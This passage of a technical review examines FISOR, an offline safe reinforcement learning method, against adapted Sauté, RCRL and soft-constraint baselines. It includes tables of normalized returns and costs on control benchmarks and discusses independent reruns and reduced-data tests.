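Zheng and colleagues trained soft-constraint methods with three cost limits on three tasks to see how much the choice of limit matters. Most were highly sensitive to it. FISOR has no cost limit to set, so it performed well without task-specific tuning. The comparison also included a version of FISOR that maximizes reward and ignores safety.

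The test shows that soft limits are inconvenient to tune, but not that they fail when tuned well. An engineer with a simulator could try several limits and keep the best. This is often impossible in offline learning, which makes FISOR's single group of settings more valuable there.

The paper also compares FISOR with its own offline versions of RCRL and Sauté. Sauté is an online method that makes the safety constraint part of the state and changes the reward to match.

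| Method | SafetyGymnasium: return, cost | BulletSafetyGym: return, cost | MetaDrive: return, cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Sauté | 0.32, 4.42 | 0.42, 5.45 | 0.13, 3.02 | 3 of 26 |
| Adapted RCRL | −0.05, 2.31 | −0.08, 17.13 | −0.05, 0.27 | 13 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 of 26 |

Sauté's return was about the same as FISOR's on the first two families, but it violated the limit far more. RCRL met the limit on half the tasks, with a return of at most 0.02 on each. On AntVelocity its return was −1.01, far below that of the worst logged run. Joint training may not explain the whole gap between RCRL and FISOR, because the adapted RCRL also lacks FISOR's diffusion policy and weighted imitation.

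### Reruns of FISOR

Tayal and colleagues retrained FISOR for the EpiFlow comparison and tested it over more episodes. The earlier scores in this table come from Zheng and colleagues, except those for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from Keswani and colleagues.

| Task | Earlier return | Return in the rerun | Earlier cost | Cost in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
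| AntVelocity | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swimmer | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| CarButton1 | −0.02 | −0.27 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Walker2d | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The rerun matches the earlier results on safety, since FISOR stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but the average return on the six tasks that Zheng and colleagues tested fell from 0.42 to 0.20. CarGoal1 changed most, from a fairly successful controller close to the limit to one that barely earned any reward and had almost no violations. The different starting states and the apparently unsuitable feasibility network described for the rerun may each explain part of this. Tayal and colleagues were also testing FISOR as a competitor to their own method.

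The zero cost on Swimmer was not reproduced in the longer test, where the normalized cost was 0.10, or one unit of cost per episode. If the original controllers had been equally unsafe, their 60 test episodes should have revealed it, so the new controllers were probably less safe.

Keswani and colleagues provide a second partial check by training FISOR on half and then a quarter of the logged trajectories. On AntRun, its cost rose from 0.03 with all the data to 0.22 with half and 0.67 with a quarter. Its cost never exceeded 0.07 on BallCircle and DroneCircle, and stayed at zero on HalfCheetah. Returns fell by at most 0.06. These results agree with those of Zheng and colleagues, who used as little as a tenth of the data.

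In the data-size test, Keswani and colleagues list the same average scores for the full dataset as in their main table, so only the smaller datasets provide new evidence. The standard deviations differ between the two on two tasks. On DroneCircle, the standard deviation of the return is 0.04 in the main table and 0.12 in the data-size test.
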